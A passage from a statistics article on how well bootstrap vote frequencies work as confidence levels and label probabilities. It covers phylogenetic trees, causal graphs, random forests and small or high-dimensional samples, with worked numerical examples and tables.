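| Straight line | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Circle of radius 3 | 0.949 | 0.914 |

With a straight line, the two calculations are mirror images and give the same answer. With a disk, the frequency is higher because the disk takes up less space than the half-plane. The confidence level is lower because the points at least 1.5 units beyond the disk lie outside a circle of radius 4.5, and that region is larger than the one beyond a straight line. Using the frequency as a confidence level would put the chance of error at 5.1 per cent instead of 8.6 per cent. If the boundary curved the other way, around the estimate's own region, the frequency would be too low.

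Efron and colleagues also give the frequency a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the analyst considers every point on the map equally likely to be the true point before seeing any data. After the analyst observes (4.5, 0), the true point has the same probability distribution as the bootstrap points. The probability that it lies outside the disk is then 0.949, the same as the frequency. The confidence level of 0.914 corresponds approximately to a different starting assumption, that every direction and every distance from the centre of the disk are equally likely.

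This is a good answer to the charge that the frequencies are always too low, but it doesn't make the frequencies calibrated for a real collection of problems. For the clinics, a flat prior makes a population 30 standard errors from the threshold as likely as one that is half a standard error away. Efron and colleagues themselves mention reasons to be sceptical of the Bayesian argument. Holmes (2003), in *Bootstrapping Phylogenetic Trees*, makes the general point that a hypothesis test gives the probability of the data under a hypothesis, and that the probability of the hypothesis given the data requires further information.

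### Second-level and multiscale corrections

Efron and colleagues give a formula for converting a frequency into a confidence level. They first express both as distances on the normal curve. If z̃ is the value for which Φ(z̃) equals the frequency, and ẑ is the value for which Φ(ẑ) equals the confidence level, then approximately

ẑ = z̃ − 2z₀.

The term z₀ measures the curvature of the boundary. To estimate it, the analyst draws bootstrap samples around a point on the boundary and finds the share that lands in the estimate's region. With a straight boundary, the share is one half and z₀ is 0, so no correction is needed. With the disk, the share is 0.567 and z₀ is 0.17. The frequency of 0.949 gives z̃ = 1.64, so ẑ is about 1.64 − 0.34 = 1.30. This gives a confidence level of 0.903, fairly close to the exact 0.914.

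Nobody can draw the map for real trees, so a computer has to find the boundary. Efron and colleagues demonstrated this on a tree of 11 malaria parasite species built from 221 variable positions in a gene.

1. They built trees from 200 bootstrap samples. One pair of species formed a clade in 193 of them, a frequency of 0.965.
2. For each of the seven samples without the clade, they mixed its column weights with the equal weights of the original data. They adjusted the mixture until the clade was just about to disappear, which put the mixture on the boundary.
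3. They drew 400 second-level bootstrap samples from each of the seven mixtures and built trees from them. The clade appeared in 1,511 of the 2,800 trees, or 54 per cent, which gives z₀ = 0.0995. (The paper prints the total as 1,151, but its seven counts add up to 1,511.)
4. They applied the correction and got a confidence level of 0.942.

The simple formula alone would give 0.947. The rest of the change comes from a small extra term, the acceleration, which allows the standard error to vary across the map. The full correction raises the estimated chance of error from 3.5 to 5.8 per cent. For another clade, it increased confidence instead, from 0.775 to 0.875.

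The gap between the frequency and the confidence level shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent columns. The correction takes about 20 times as much computing as the plain frequency. Efron and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 replicates in total, although 50 or 100 are enough for a rough frequency.

In 2002, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed the multiscale bootstrap, which avoids searching for the boundary. The analyst draws bootstrap samples of several sizes and observes how the frequency changes. If the samples contain m records instead of n, their scatter grows by a factor σ = √(n/m), and the frequency is approximately

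Φ(v/σ + cσ),

where v is the distance to the boundary and c measures its curvature. Fitting this formula to the frequencies gives v and c, and the confidence level is then Φ(v − c).

In the two cases on the map, samples a quarter of the usual size double the scatter. The frequency then falls from 0.933 to 0.773 for the straight boundary, but only from 0.949 to 0.850 for the disk. Solving for the disk gives v = 1.49 and c = 0.15, so the confidence level is 0.91. The exact value is 0.914, so two sample sizes are enough here to remove most of the error.

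### More than two possible answers

Both corrections assume that the boundary is smooth and separates two regions, but real data can lie close to a point where the regions for several trees meet. In Holmes's example of 60 DNA positions from four species, the grouping of one pair of species had a frequency of 57 per cent. After she changed a single letter in the DNA of one species, three trees fitted the data equally well, and each of the three possible groupings had a frequency of about a third.

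According to Simon, Susko showed in 2009 that one minus the bootstrap frequency is not even approximately a P value for trees, but that the error is on the cautious side. If a clade chosen in advance does not exist, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that its frequency will reach 95 per cent.

Three competing answers are enough to produce this effect. Suppose the clinic applies its majority rule to three diagnoses that are equally common in the population. A diagnosis chosen in advance then has a frequency above 0.95 in only about 1 per cent of training sets, compared with 5 per cent when there are two equally common diagnoses. A frequency above 0.95 is therefore stronger evidence against a three-way tie than against a two-way tie.

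The meaning of the percentage also depends on what the analyst considers a new sample. If only one DNA position supports a branch and no others contradict it, the branch appears in about 63 per cent of bootstrap samples, because that is how many include the position. Three such positions give 95 per cent. Lemoine and Gascuel (2024), in *The Bayesian Phylogenetic Bootstrap and its Application to Short Trees and Branches*, argue that 63 per cent is too low for data such as complete virus genomes, where a branch with a single mutation is very likely to be correct. Because a complete genome has no further positions to sample, they treat the sequences as all the available information and give the positions random weights from a Bayesian model, which raises the expected support for such a branch to about 90 per cent.

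### Learning the probability from simulated trees

Efron's second-level correction has had little practical use. Ecker, Huchon and colleagues (2024), in *A machine-learning-based alternative to phylogenetic bootstrap*, note that no common tree-building software includes it. They instead trained a model to predict whether a branch is real. They simulated DNA data along each of 6,000 trees from a database of trees based on real data. They then inferred a tree from each simulated data set with standard software and checked every inferred branch against the true tree. The model learned from features such as the lengths of nearby branches and how much worse the data fitted slightly rearranged trees.

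On simulated data that the model had not seen, its probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.002 for trees from the program IQTREE. Ecker and colleagues tested standard bootstrap frequencies with another program, RAxML-NG, and found an error of 0.017, with frequencies above 50 per cent slightly too low. IQTREE's "ultrafast" approximation to the bootstrap had an error of 0.043 and was too high throughout. The standard frequencies were therefore fairly well calibrated on average in these simulations, and they underestimated accuracy by less than Hillis and Bull had reported.

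The comparison favours the trained model, because Ecker and colleagues fitted its probabilities to known answers and did not do the same for the bootstrap. But the model was also better at telling real branches from false ones, which recalibration alone would not achieve. It scored a randomly chosen real branch above a randomly chosen false one 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the standard bootstrap on RAxML-NG trees. Adding existing support values, including the bootstrap frequency, to the model's features did not improve its performance. The model's median running time was 6.5 minutes, compared with 138 for the bootstrap.

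Its probabilities rely on real evolution resembling the simulations. When Ecker and colleagues simulated data with a complex model of DNA change and inferred trees with a much simpler one, the calibration error rose but stayed below 0.023.

When genes have different histories, bootstrap frequencies from very long DNA sequences approach 100 per cent even for some false clades, as Sharma and Kumar (2025) describe in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*. Adding replicates or resampling a second time is unlikely to fix this. A second round of resampling still retains about 39 per cent of the distinct positions, which Sharma and Kumar consider far too many to reveal the disagreement between genes.

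### Arrows in causal graphs

Researchers have also tested bootstrap frequencies on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, one arrow might run from alcohol use to liver disorder and another from liver disorder to fatigue. A causal discovery algorithm infers the arrows from a table of records. The analyst can resample the records many times, rerun the algorithm on each resample, and calculate the share of the resulting graphs that contain each arrow.

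*Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024), which describes software that reports bootstrap frequencies, interprets an arrow's frequency as the probability that the algorithm would output the arrow, and warns against reading it as the probability that the arrow is real. *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration* (2017) states that even an unlimited number of bootstrap samples would not guarantee calibrated frequencies.

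Kummerfeld and Rix (2019), in *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery*, measured how far bootstrap frequencies were from the truth. They generated data sets of 100 to 1,000 records from known graphs and ran Greedy Equivalence Search on 200 bootstrap samples of each. This algorithm looks for a graph that fits the data well without too many arrows.

The first tests used random graphs of 100 variables and 100 arrows, in which each variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Even with 100 records, the frequencies were typically within 10 percentage points of the observed share of correct arrows, and the gap shrank quickly as the number of records grew. When the two differed, the frequency was usually lower than the share of correct arrows, as in Hillis and Bull's favourable conditions.

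The results were less consistent for two graphs that medical experts had designed. In a model of liver disorders with 70 variables, the frequencies were usually too high but still fairly close to the truth. The algorithm missed most of the real arrows, however, so good calibration did not mean that it had recovered the graph. In a model of birth asphyxia with 20 variables, calibration was poor. It got worse as the number of records rose from 100 to about 500, and then improved up to 1,000.

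Kummerfeld and Rix could not explain why calibration was good in some cases and bad in others. They cite Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner, who found well-calibrated frequencies with a different search algorithm, and Steck and Jaakkola, who found that a common scoring rule selects too many arrows when the data are bootstrap samples. Good calibration with one algorithm and one kind of data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration with another combination.

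### Which lessons apply to classifiers?

The threshold example applies most directly to classifiers whose predictions settle as the training set grows, such as the majority rule or a linear classifier. For an input near the decision boundary, the frequency varies widely between training sets, and curvature can make it too high or too low as a confidence level. The theory fits nearest-neighbour models and fully grown trees less well because they copy the labels of nearby records, so the bootstrap has no stable distance to a boundary to measure.

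Picking out high frequencies after seeing the results is risky for both trees and classifiers. Holmes warns that putting a percentage on every branch of a tree encourages readers to run many tests at once without correcting for it. A classifier can produce thousands of frequencies from one training set. On average, about 10 per cent of inputs exactly on a smooth boundary between two classes will have a frequency above 0.95 for one class or the other. These errors also tend to occur together, because an unusual training set can shift the boundary past many similar inputs at once.

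Efron's correction would take a lot of computation for a classifier, because each input has its own boundary in the space of possible training sets and would need its own search and second-level replicates. The multiscale bootstrap is more practical, since the same replicates at each sample size can be used for every input.

The evidence on accuracy from clades and simulated causal graphs does not apply to predictions such as a patient's diagnosis. A clade is either real or not, and each arrow in a simulated causal graph has one correct answer. With enough data and a method that converges on the truth, both the frequency of a real clade and the probability that it is real approach 1. But a diagnosis can remain uncertain even when its frequency approaches 1.

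In the majority-rule example, correcting for curvature would at most give the clinic a more accurate level of confidence that most of its patients are ill. The next patient's chance of being ill would still be 55 per cent.

Bootstrap percentages are easier to check against real outcomes for classifiers than for evolutionary trees. Biologists rarely know the true tree, so they have had to test their percentages mainly on simulations. A clinic that uses a classifier can wait for its new patients' diagnoses and count how often the predictions were right.

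## When are the frequencies too extreme, and when too moderate?

When the clinic makes this count, it may find that its frequencies were too extreme or too moderate as label probabilities. Which it finds depends on whether two replicates agree more or less often than a single replicate is right.

Bootstrap frequencies are too extreme on average if replicates agree with one another more often than they are correct, and too moderate if they agree less often. To see why, suppose we pick a replicate at random and note the class it predicts for a new patient. The frequency of that class is the chance that a second randomly chosen replicate predicts it too, so the average frequency of the noted class over many patients is the rate at which two replicates agree. If the frequencies were calibrated, this would also be the rate at which the noted class is correct.

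In the earlier nearest-neighbour example with a label probability of 0.7, two replicates agree 77 per cent of the time, but each is right only 58 per cent of the time, so the frequencies are too extreme. Even if the two rates were equal, the frequencies could still be miscalibrated, because those that are too high for some patients can offset those that are too low for others.

### Mistakes that every replicate repeats

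Suppose an illness disturbs a hormone, so that ill patients tend to have very low or very high readings. Readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Of patients with readings below 2 or above 6, 90 per cent are ill, while between 2 and 6 only 10 per cent are. A clinic uses a linear classifier to predict who is ill. Because the classifier uses only this one reading, it has a single cut-off and predicts "ill" for everyone above it.

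The best cut-off is 6, which gives the wrong diagnosis for 26 per cent of patients. With 1,000 records, almost every bootstrap sample leads to a cut-off near 6. The bootstrap frequency of "healthy" is therefore nearly 100 per cent for a new patient with a reading of 1, although 90 per cent of such patients are ill. The frequency is accurate only as a replication probability. A model with two cut-offs would be wrong for only 10 per cent of patients, but this cannot be inferred from the agreement among the replicates.

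With only 50 records, some replicates would put the cut-off near 0 and predict "ill" for this patient. With more records, the replicates would all give the same prediction, but it would still be wrong.

Shaker and Hüllermeier show the same kind of bias in simulated data with two features. They drew each class from a bell-shaped distribution and fitted logistic regression, a linear method that outputs probabilities. The estimates were close to the true probabilities when the two distributions were equally wide, which makes the ideal boundary a straight line. When one was much wider, the ideal boundary was curved and the estimates were systematically off. They fitted one model without bootstrapping it, but bootstrap replicates would share the error because it comes from the model's linear form.

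Methods for building evolutionary trees can fail in this way too, settling on a wrong tree as the data grow. Biologists call such methods inconsistent. Parsimony can be inconsistent when two distantly related lineages both evolve much faster than the rest. The two lineages acquire some of the same DNA letters by coincidence, and parsimony treats the matches as evidence of common ancestry.

Suppose exactly 6 per cent of the positions in a DNA data set favour the false grouping, 4 per cent favour the true one, and the rest favour neither. The bootstrap frequency of the false grouping is then about 74 per cent with 100 positions, 98 per cent with 1,000 and practically 100 per cent with 10,000.

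### Pure leaves and very few labels

Decision trees can fit curved boundaries, so they largely avoid this kind of shared mistake. But fully grown trees can still give extreme frequencies, because each vote depends on very few labels.

Margineantu and Dietterich note that the class shares in a tree's leaves tend to be too close to 0 or 1, because the algorithm has already used the same records to choose the splits. Suppose four patients remain in a group, two ill and two healthy, and none of the recorded features is related to the illness. Each feature still has a one in three chance of separating the ill from the healthy perfectly. With ten unrelated features to choose from, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one does so. The algorithm then splits on that feature and produces two leaves with class shares of 0 and 1, purely by coincidence.

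Averaging over many trees helps only if the trees rely on different records. Suppose half of all patients have a 0.3 probability of being ill and the other half 0.7, and each patient's frequency is the unweighted average of the labels of four similar patients. The table shows how often each frequency occurs and how many of the patients who receive it are ill.

| Frequency of "ill" | Share of patients | Share of these who are ill |
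|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 26% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 64% |
| 1.00 | 12% | 69% |

The frequencies are much too extreme, even though they average exactly 0.7 for patients whose probability is 0.7. A frequency of 1 usually means four labels happened to match. If each frequency averaged 100 labels instead, nearly all would be within 10 percentage points of 0.3 or 0.7.

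Shaker and Hüllermeier plotted a default random forest's estimates against the true probabilities in their simulation. The estimates showed no systematic bias but scattered widely around the diagonal. In an ordinary reliability diagram, the same scatter appears as overconfidence, because the highest estimates include some that chance pushed up.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

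Larger leaves would base each estimate on more labels, but they would also group patients with different probabilities. Margineantu and Dietterich give the example of a leaf for everyone with blood pressure above 160. If 90 of the 100 patients in it have heart disease, the tree gives a probability of 0.9 to a patient at 161 and to one at 250, although the second is surely at greater risk.

Shaker and Hüllermeier use a known way of splitting the expected Brier score to describe this trade-off. For each case, let p be the stated probability, c the true share of positive cases among all those given the same p, and q the case's own label probability. The score is the sum of three parts:

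- The calibration loss is the average squared difference between p and c.
- The grouping loss is the average squared difference between c and q.
- The irreducible loss is what would remain if every stated probability were exactly q.

The three trees in their small example, whose total scores appeared earlier, divide up as follows. Each figure is summed over both classes.

| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
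|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Pure leaves | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(The parts in the last row add up to 0.76, presumably because of rounding.)

After one split, the tree gives a probability of 0.8 to a group in which the true share is 0.75. Squaring the difference of 0.05 and adding it up over both classes gives the calibration loss of 0.005. In the tree with pure leaves, a calibration loss of 0.29 corresponds to a typical gap of 38 percentage points, which we would expect if the tree always gave its predicted class a probability of 1 and was right about 62 per cent of the time.

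The grouping loss rises here from 0.025 to 0.12, although finer splits usually reduce it. The tree with pure leaves can only output 0 or 1, so all the cases given 1 count as a single group, however many leaves they come from. One unusual training record also led the tree to put some cases in the wrong group.

These figures describe single trees. In a forest, averaging removes some of the chance variation between leaves, but tree depth still matters. Shaker and Hüllermeier trained forests on 1,000 simulated records with two features, 500 from each of two overlapping clouds. They limited the trees to 2, 4 or 8 successive splits, which allows at most 4, 16 or 256 leaves. The forest of depth 4 was the best calibrated. At depth 2, the leaves combine records that are too different. At depth 8, the leaves can contain as few as four records on average, and the estimates were noisier.

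The best depth will differ for other data, since this was one simulated data set. In a related test on the same data, forests of 50 and 500 trees came closer to the true probabilities than a forest of 5.

### Overlapping classes and the number of features

Pure leaves distort the frequencies most when the classes overlap heavily, because the true probabilities are then far from 0 and 1. Shaker and Hüllermeier tested this by moving two bell-shaped clouds of data apart in 20 steps, from complete overlap to almost none. They used 2, 5, 10 and 20 features, with 1,000 records each time, and averaged the results over five runs.

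They compared three forests. The first used scikit-learn's default settings, with 100 trees of unlimited depth. The second used the same settings but with 500 trees. For the third, they kept 100 trees and chose the depth, leaf size and other settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests settings on records left out of training.

With heavy overlap and few features, the default forest and the 500-tree forest both gave probabilities that were too extreme. Extra trees did not fix this because they drew on the same few nearby labels. The tuned forest did better. When the classes overlap completely, the features contain no information about the label, so the best tree has no splits and gives everyone the same probability.

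The problem shrank as the number of features grew. Shaker and Hüllermeier attribute this to greater variety among the trees. With 20 features, trees can reach an input through many combinations of splits, so their votes are based on more records.

More features did not generally improve the estimates. At moderate overlap, the error against the true probabilities increased with the number of features. The expected calibration error, by contrast, tended to be lowest at moderate overlap, but Shaker and Hüllermeier could not confirm that it measured calibration correctly there.

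They describe heavy overlap as rare in practice. That may be true of common benchmark data sets, but it may not hold for outcomes that are hard to predict from the available records, such as whether a treated patient will relapse.

### Why noise pulls frequencies away from 0 and 1

Too much variety among the trees can also make the frequencies too moderate. Suppose a patient is certain to be healthy, so perfect trees would all predict "healthy". If random differences in training cause each tree to make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the frequency of "ill" rises from 0 to 0.1. Errors in the other direction cannot offset this, because a frequency cannot fall below 0.

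More generally, if a noise-free frequency would be f and noise flips each vote with probability e, the expected frequency is

f + e(1 − 2f).

If each replicate's vote has a probability e = 0.1 of being flipped, a frequency of 0 becomes 0.10, 0.2 becomes 0.26, 0.5 stays the same, 0.8 becomes 0.74 and 1 becomes 0.90. Adding replicates does not reduce this shift towards 0.5, because the share of flipped votes settles at 10 per cent.

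When the true answers are certain, each replicate is right 90 per cent of the time. But two replicates that make independent mistakes agree only 82 per cent of the time, so the frequencies are too moderate.

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight classification problems. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and tested it on between 4,366 and 35,222 others. Bagged trees were well calibrated on most of the problems. Random forests were less well calibrated on five of the eight, and their predictions were pushed slightly towards the middle. They suggested that this happens because restricting the features at each split makes the individual trees noisier.

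The pattern across problems partly supports their explanation. The distortion was clearest in two tasks based on recognising letters, such as telling A–M from N–Z. Very few of these cases are ambiguous, so most correct probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where noise has the largest effect. The random forest was well calibrated on a particle-physics problem with heavily overlapping classes.

These results come from 2005. For each problem, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tried many versions of each method and plotted the one with the best calibration, before or after a correction, so a forest with arbitrary settings could be less well calibrated than the plots show. They still ranked random forests among the three best methods for uncorrected probabilities, along with bagged trees and neural networks.

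Restricting the features can also moderate a forest by making it average over unlike records, as in Olson and Wyner's simulation.

### Averaging forecasts based on different information

An average of forecasts can be too moderate even if each forecast is calibrated. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill, and two doctors each use a different test. Each test is correct for 80 per cent of the ill and 80 per cent of the healthy, and the two tests' errors are independent. Each doctor gives a probability of illness of 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, so both doctors are calibrated.

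Both tests are positive for 320 ill patients (0.8 × 0.8 × 500) and 20 healthy ones (0.2 × 0.2 × 500). A patient with two positive tests is therefore ill with probability 320/340, or 0.94, but the average of the two forecasts is still 0.8.

| Test results | Patients | Average forecast | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 340 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One of each | 320 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both negative | 340 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

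Averaging does not count the second positive test as additional evidence. The correct way to combine the tests is to multiply the odds. The odds of illness start even, and each positive test multiplies them by four, so two positive tests give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state the general result that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them receive some weight. They conclude that such averages need correction even when the individual forecasts are calibrated, and propose transforming the average with a fitted curve. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Hora proved a similar result in 2004 for forecasts of continuous quantities.

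A short calculation for two forecasts shows why the result holds and which way the error goes. Let Y be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let m be the average of the forecasts p₁ and p₂. If p₁ is calibrated, then p₁Y and p₁² have the same average over all patients. The same is true of p₂Y and p₂². If m were calibrated too, mY and m² would also have the same average, but the average of mY is larger by a quarter of the average of (p₁ − p₂)². The best-fitting line through the reliability diagram therefore has a slope of

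1 + mean of (p₁ − p₂)² / (4 × variance of m).

A slope of 1 is consistent with calibration, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. In the two-doctor example, the slope is 1 + 0.1152/(4 × 0.0612) = 1.47. The underconfidence disappears only if the two forecasts are always the same. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* likewise describes averages as more underconfident when the forecasters are more diverse.

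This effect is usually weaker for bootstrap replicates, because they share much of their evidence. Two replicates have on average about 63 per cent of their distinct records in common, and they use the same information about the new patient. If the second doctor were looking at a copy of the first doctor's test result, the correct probability after two positive results would be 0.8, the same as the average. If the second result were a copy half the time, and nobody knew when, the correct probability would be 0.86.

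Trees in a random forest are a little more like doctors with different tests, since each tree may split on different features. But Ranjan and Gneiting's result does not apply directly to votes from pure leaves, because a tree that outputs only 0 or 1 is usually badly overconfident. Averaging offsets some of this overconfidence and can roughly cancel it.

This may explain some puzzling results that Shaker and Hüllermeier cite. Two studies from 2021 found that calibrating the individual models before averaging them made the final calibration worse. In 2008, Boström found that forests had better Brier scores when the trees voted than when they averaged their leaf probabilities, because the averages were too close to uniform. In both cases, the individual models had less overconfidence to offset the effect of averaging.

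### A forest that classifies stars

A random forest can be accurate but have modest confidence. Gonzales, Simón-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods*, trained and tested several classifiers on the light spectra of 1,535 stars, mostly hot and massive ones. One task was to sort the stars into six spectral classes, which are based on the lines in a star's spectrum. A random forest of 100 trees classified 88.9 per cent of the 307 test stars correctly, the best result of the six methods. Its median confidence, the probability it gave to the predicted class, was only about 0.75.

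Calibration depends on the average confidence, and the median limits how high that average can be. If half the stars have a confidence of 0.75 or less and none can exceed 1, the average is at most 0.875. Even this maximum, which unrealistically assumes a confidence of 1 for every star in the other half, is slightly below the accuracy. The forest's confidence was therefore too moderate on average for these test stars.

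The comparison does not show how accurate the forest was at each level of confidence, because Gonzales and colleagues did not publish a reliability diagram. Predictions with a confidence of 0.95 could still have been right less than 95 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. For several of the 34 stars counted as errors, Gonzales and colleagues concluded from the spectrum that the forest's class was more plausible than the catalogue's. Correcting those catalogue labels would raise the accuracy and widen the gap.

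Gonzales and colleagues attribute the moderate confidence to competing votes for stars near the boundary between two classes, and argue that it reflects real ambiguity. Such ambiguity exists, since 76 per cent of misclassified stars were near a boundary. But if the confidence reflected only real ambiguity, its average would match the accuracy.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. Gonzales and colleagues describe the trees as voting, but the software averages the class shares in the leaves. They limited the trees to six successive splits, so many leaves probably contained several classes. For each split, the software could also choose from only about 110 of the 12,199 measured wavelengths. Mixed leaves, noisy trees and averaging trees that used different information could all have contributed.

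Two other methods in the comparison, XGBoost and LightGBM, had a median confidence of 0.97 or more but were right only 87 per cent of the time. They use boosting, which trains trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The difference between these methods and the forest is a reason to calibrate confidence values before comparing them across different types of model.

### Predicting the direction of the error

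The table below gives the likely direction of error when someone reads a vote share or an average of leaf probabilities as a label probability. For trees, it is based mainly on simulations and the eight problems from 2005, so it is only a first guess. An analyst who has labelled cases not used in training can check the guess for vote shares by comparing how often two replicates agree with how often one is right. The first row assumes few features, because the replicates of a linear model can differ much more when it has many features for its number of records.

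| Learner | Noise and overlap | Number of features | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier or another inflexible rule, by vote | Noisy labels, or a true boundary the model cannot fit | Few | Too extreme, and often worse with more data |
| Forest with pure leaves | Heavy overlap between classes | Few | Too extreme |
| Forest with pure leaves | Heavy overlap between classes | Many | Less extreme, sometimes close to calibrated |
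| Bagged trees that may use every feature at each split | Clearly separated classes | Moderate or many | Close to calibrated |
| Random forest with few candidate features per split | Clearly separated classes, noisy trees | Moderate or many | Too moderate |
| Average of probabilities from large or smoothed leaves | Many cases with true probabilities near 0 or 1 | Any | Too moderate |

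## How do small or unrepresentative samples distort the frequencies?

The predictions in this table assume that the training set resembles the population, and so does the bootstrap, because every bootstrap sample comes from the training records. If those records vary less than the population does, the replicates agree too often. If the training records include too many ill patients, so do nearly all the bootstrap samples.

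### Too little variation in very small samples

Suppose a clinic measures a hormone in five patients to find out whether the population's average level is above a threshold. If the population's variance is σ², the mean of n independent measurements has a variance of σ²/n. Because σ² is unknown, the bootstrap in effect replaces it with the average squared distance between the measurements and their own mean. On average, this estimate is only (n − 1)/n times σ², because the measurements lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. With five patients, the bootstrap variance of the mean is on average 80 per cent of the correct value.

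The simple bootstrap interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread. It extends 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to either side of the mean, which would be right for 95 per cent confidence if the standard error were exact. But five measurements can easily vary much less than the population does, which makes the interval too short. For normally distributed data, Student's t distribution allows for this. With n = 5, the two faults combine as follows.

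1. The bootstrap standard error is √(4/5), or 0.894, times the usual estimate, which corrects for the factor of (n − 1)/n.
2. The interval therefore extends 1.96 × 0.894 = 1.753 of the usual standard errors to each side. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom requires 2.776.
3. A variable with this t distribution is above 1.753 with probability 0.077 and below −1.753 equally often.
4. The interval misses the true mean 15.4 per cent of the time, so it covers it about 85 per cent of the time instead of 95.

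Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, does the same calculation for larger samples and works out how far the interval must extend to correct for both faults. His adjustment also applies to bootstrap frequencies. Suppose each replicate predicts "above" if the mean of its bootstrap sample is above the threshold. The last column shows the frequency of "above" that the clinic would need for 97.5 per cent confidence that the population's mean is above the threshold.

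| Records | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Frequency needed for 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 20 | 93% | 98.4% |
| 40 | 94% | 98.0% |
| 80 | 94% | 97.7% |

By the same reasoning, if the population's mean is exactly at the threshold, the frequency of "above" exceeds 95 per cent in about 11 per cent of samples of five and 8 per cent of samples of ten, when it should do so in only 5 per cent. The adjustment improves coverage a lot, but Hesterberg found that coverage was still poor with five records. In his simulations, the adjustment also improved coverage for skewed data, although it has no term for skewness.

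Resampling within small groups can make bootstrap standard errors much too small, even when the total sample is large. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare cheating that had only two people in each group. Resampling each group separately made the standard error too small by a factor of √(1/2), or about 29 per cent, and adding more groups would not have corrected this. He concludes that people who save the bootstrap for small samples and use classical formulas for large ones have it backwards.

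He also warns that the bootstrap can work poorly when a result depends on only a few records, as the median of a small sample does. The same problem affects nearest-neighbour models and fully grown trees, as the ten-patient clinic showed.

### Classes with only a few records

A large training set can contain few records of a rare class. If k of the n records belong to the class, a bootstrap sample misses all of them with probability (1 − k/n)ⁿ, which is close to e^−k when n is large. The probability is about 37 per cent for one record, 14 per cent for two, 5 per cent for three and less than 1 per cent for five.

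A replicate cannot predict a class that is absent from its training data. If only one of the clinic's patients had a certain disease, at most about 63 per cent of replicates can predict that disease, even for a new patient with identical test results. With three such patients, the limit is about 95 per cent.

Even with this limit, the frequency can be well above or below the true probability. If only one record in the sample has the disease, a nearest-neighbour model gives the disease a frequency of 63 per cent for every new patient whose closest match is that record. The true probability for such patients could be 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and one label is very little evidence either way.

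Resampling each class separately keeps every class in every bootstrap sample. But a class with one record contributes the same record every time, so the replicates show no variation within that class. This is the extreme case of the narrowness problem, since (n − 1)/n is 0 when n = 1.

Rare classes cause similar trouble when an analyst resamples a test set to put error bars on a fixed model's score. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured this for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly positive cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

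F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Anglin simulated populations in which 10 per cent of the cases were positive, with precision and recall between 50 and 95 per cent. She drew 1,000 test sets of each size from 30 to 500 cases and resampled each one 2,000 times. With 30 to 100 cases, the usual 95 per cent intervals rarely reached even 90 per cent coverage of the true F1 score. With 100 to 300 cases, coverage was still often below 95 per cent.

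Anglin's results for recall alone show how this happens. A model with a true recall of 95 per cent finds all ten positive cases in a sample 60 per cent of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Every resample of those ten cases then also has a recall of 100 per cent, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to that single value and misses the true recall. She found that the intervals contained the true recall only 38 per cent of the time in this case.

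To fix this, she adds four imaginary cases to the test set before resampling it: one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative. The resamples can then include kinds of error missing from the real test set. With these pseudo-counts, coverage for F1 was almost always about 95 per cent.

Adding imaginary records to a training set is harder, because each one needs a value for every feature as well as a label. The Laplace correction that Margineantu and Dietterich used is similar, but it adds imaginary records to a leaf after the tree has chosen its splits.

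### Many features for the number of records

A sample of 500 records is also small if a model has to estimate 250 weights from it. El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied this problem in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They simulated data sets of 500 records, used two common resampling methods to compute 95 per cent intervals for one of the weights, and checked how often each method's intervals missed the true value.

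- The residual bootstrap keeps every record's features. The analyst fits the model, calculates the residuals (the differences between the actual and fitted outcomes), and creates new outcomes by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values.
- The pairs bootstrap resamples whole records, as bagging does.

With p features and n records, the residual bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. They missed the true weight 10 to 15 per cent of the time when p/n was 0.3, and about 20 per cent of the time when it was 0.5. The pairs bootstrap gave intervals that were too wide. When p/n was 0.5, they almost never missed the true weight, and were 80 per cent wider than necessary in the simplest simulation. With less regular features, they were up to 3.5 times the correct width.

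The residual bootstrap goes wrong because a model with many weights partly fits the noise in its training data, so its residuals are smaller than the true errors. For least-squares regression, the variance of the residuals is only about 1 − p/n times that of the errors. This shrinkage alone would make the intervals miss about 10 per cent of the time at p/n = 0.3 and 17 per cent at 0.5, which accounts for most of what El Karoui and Purdom observed.

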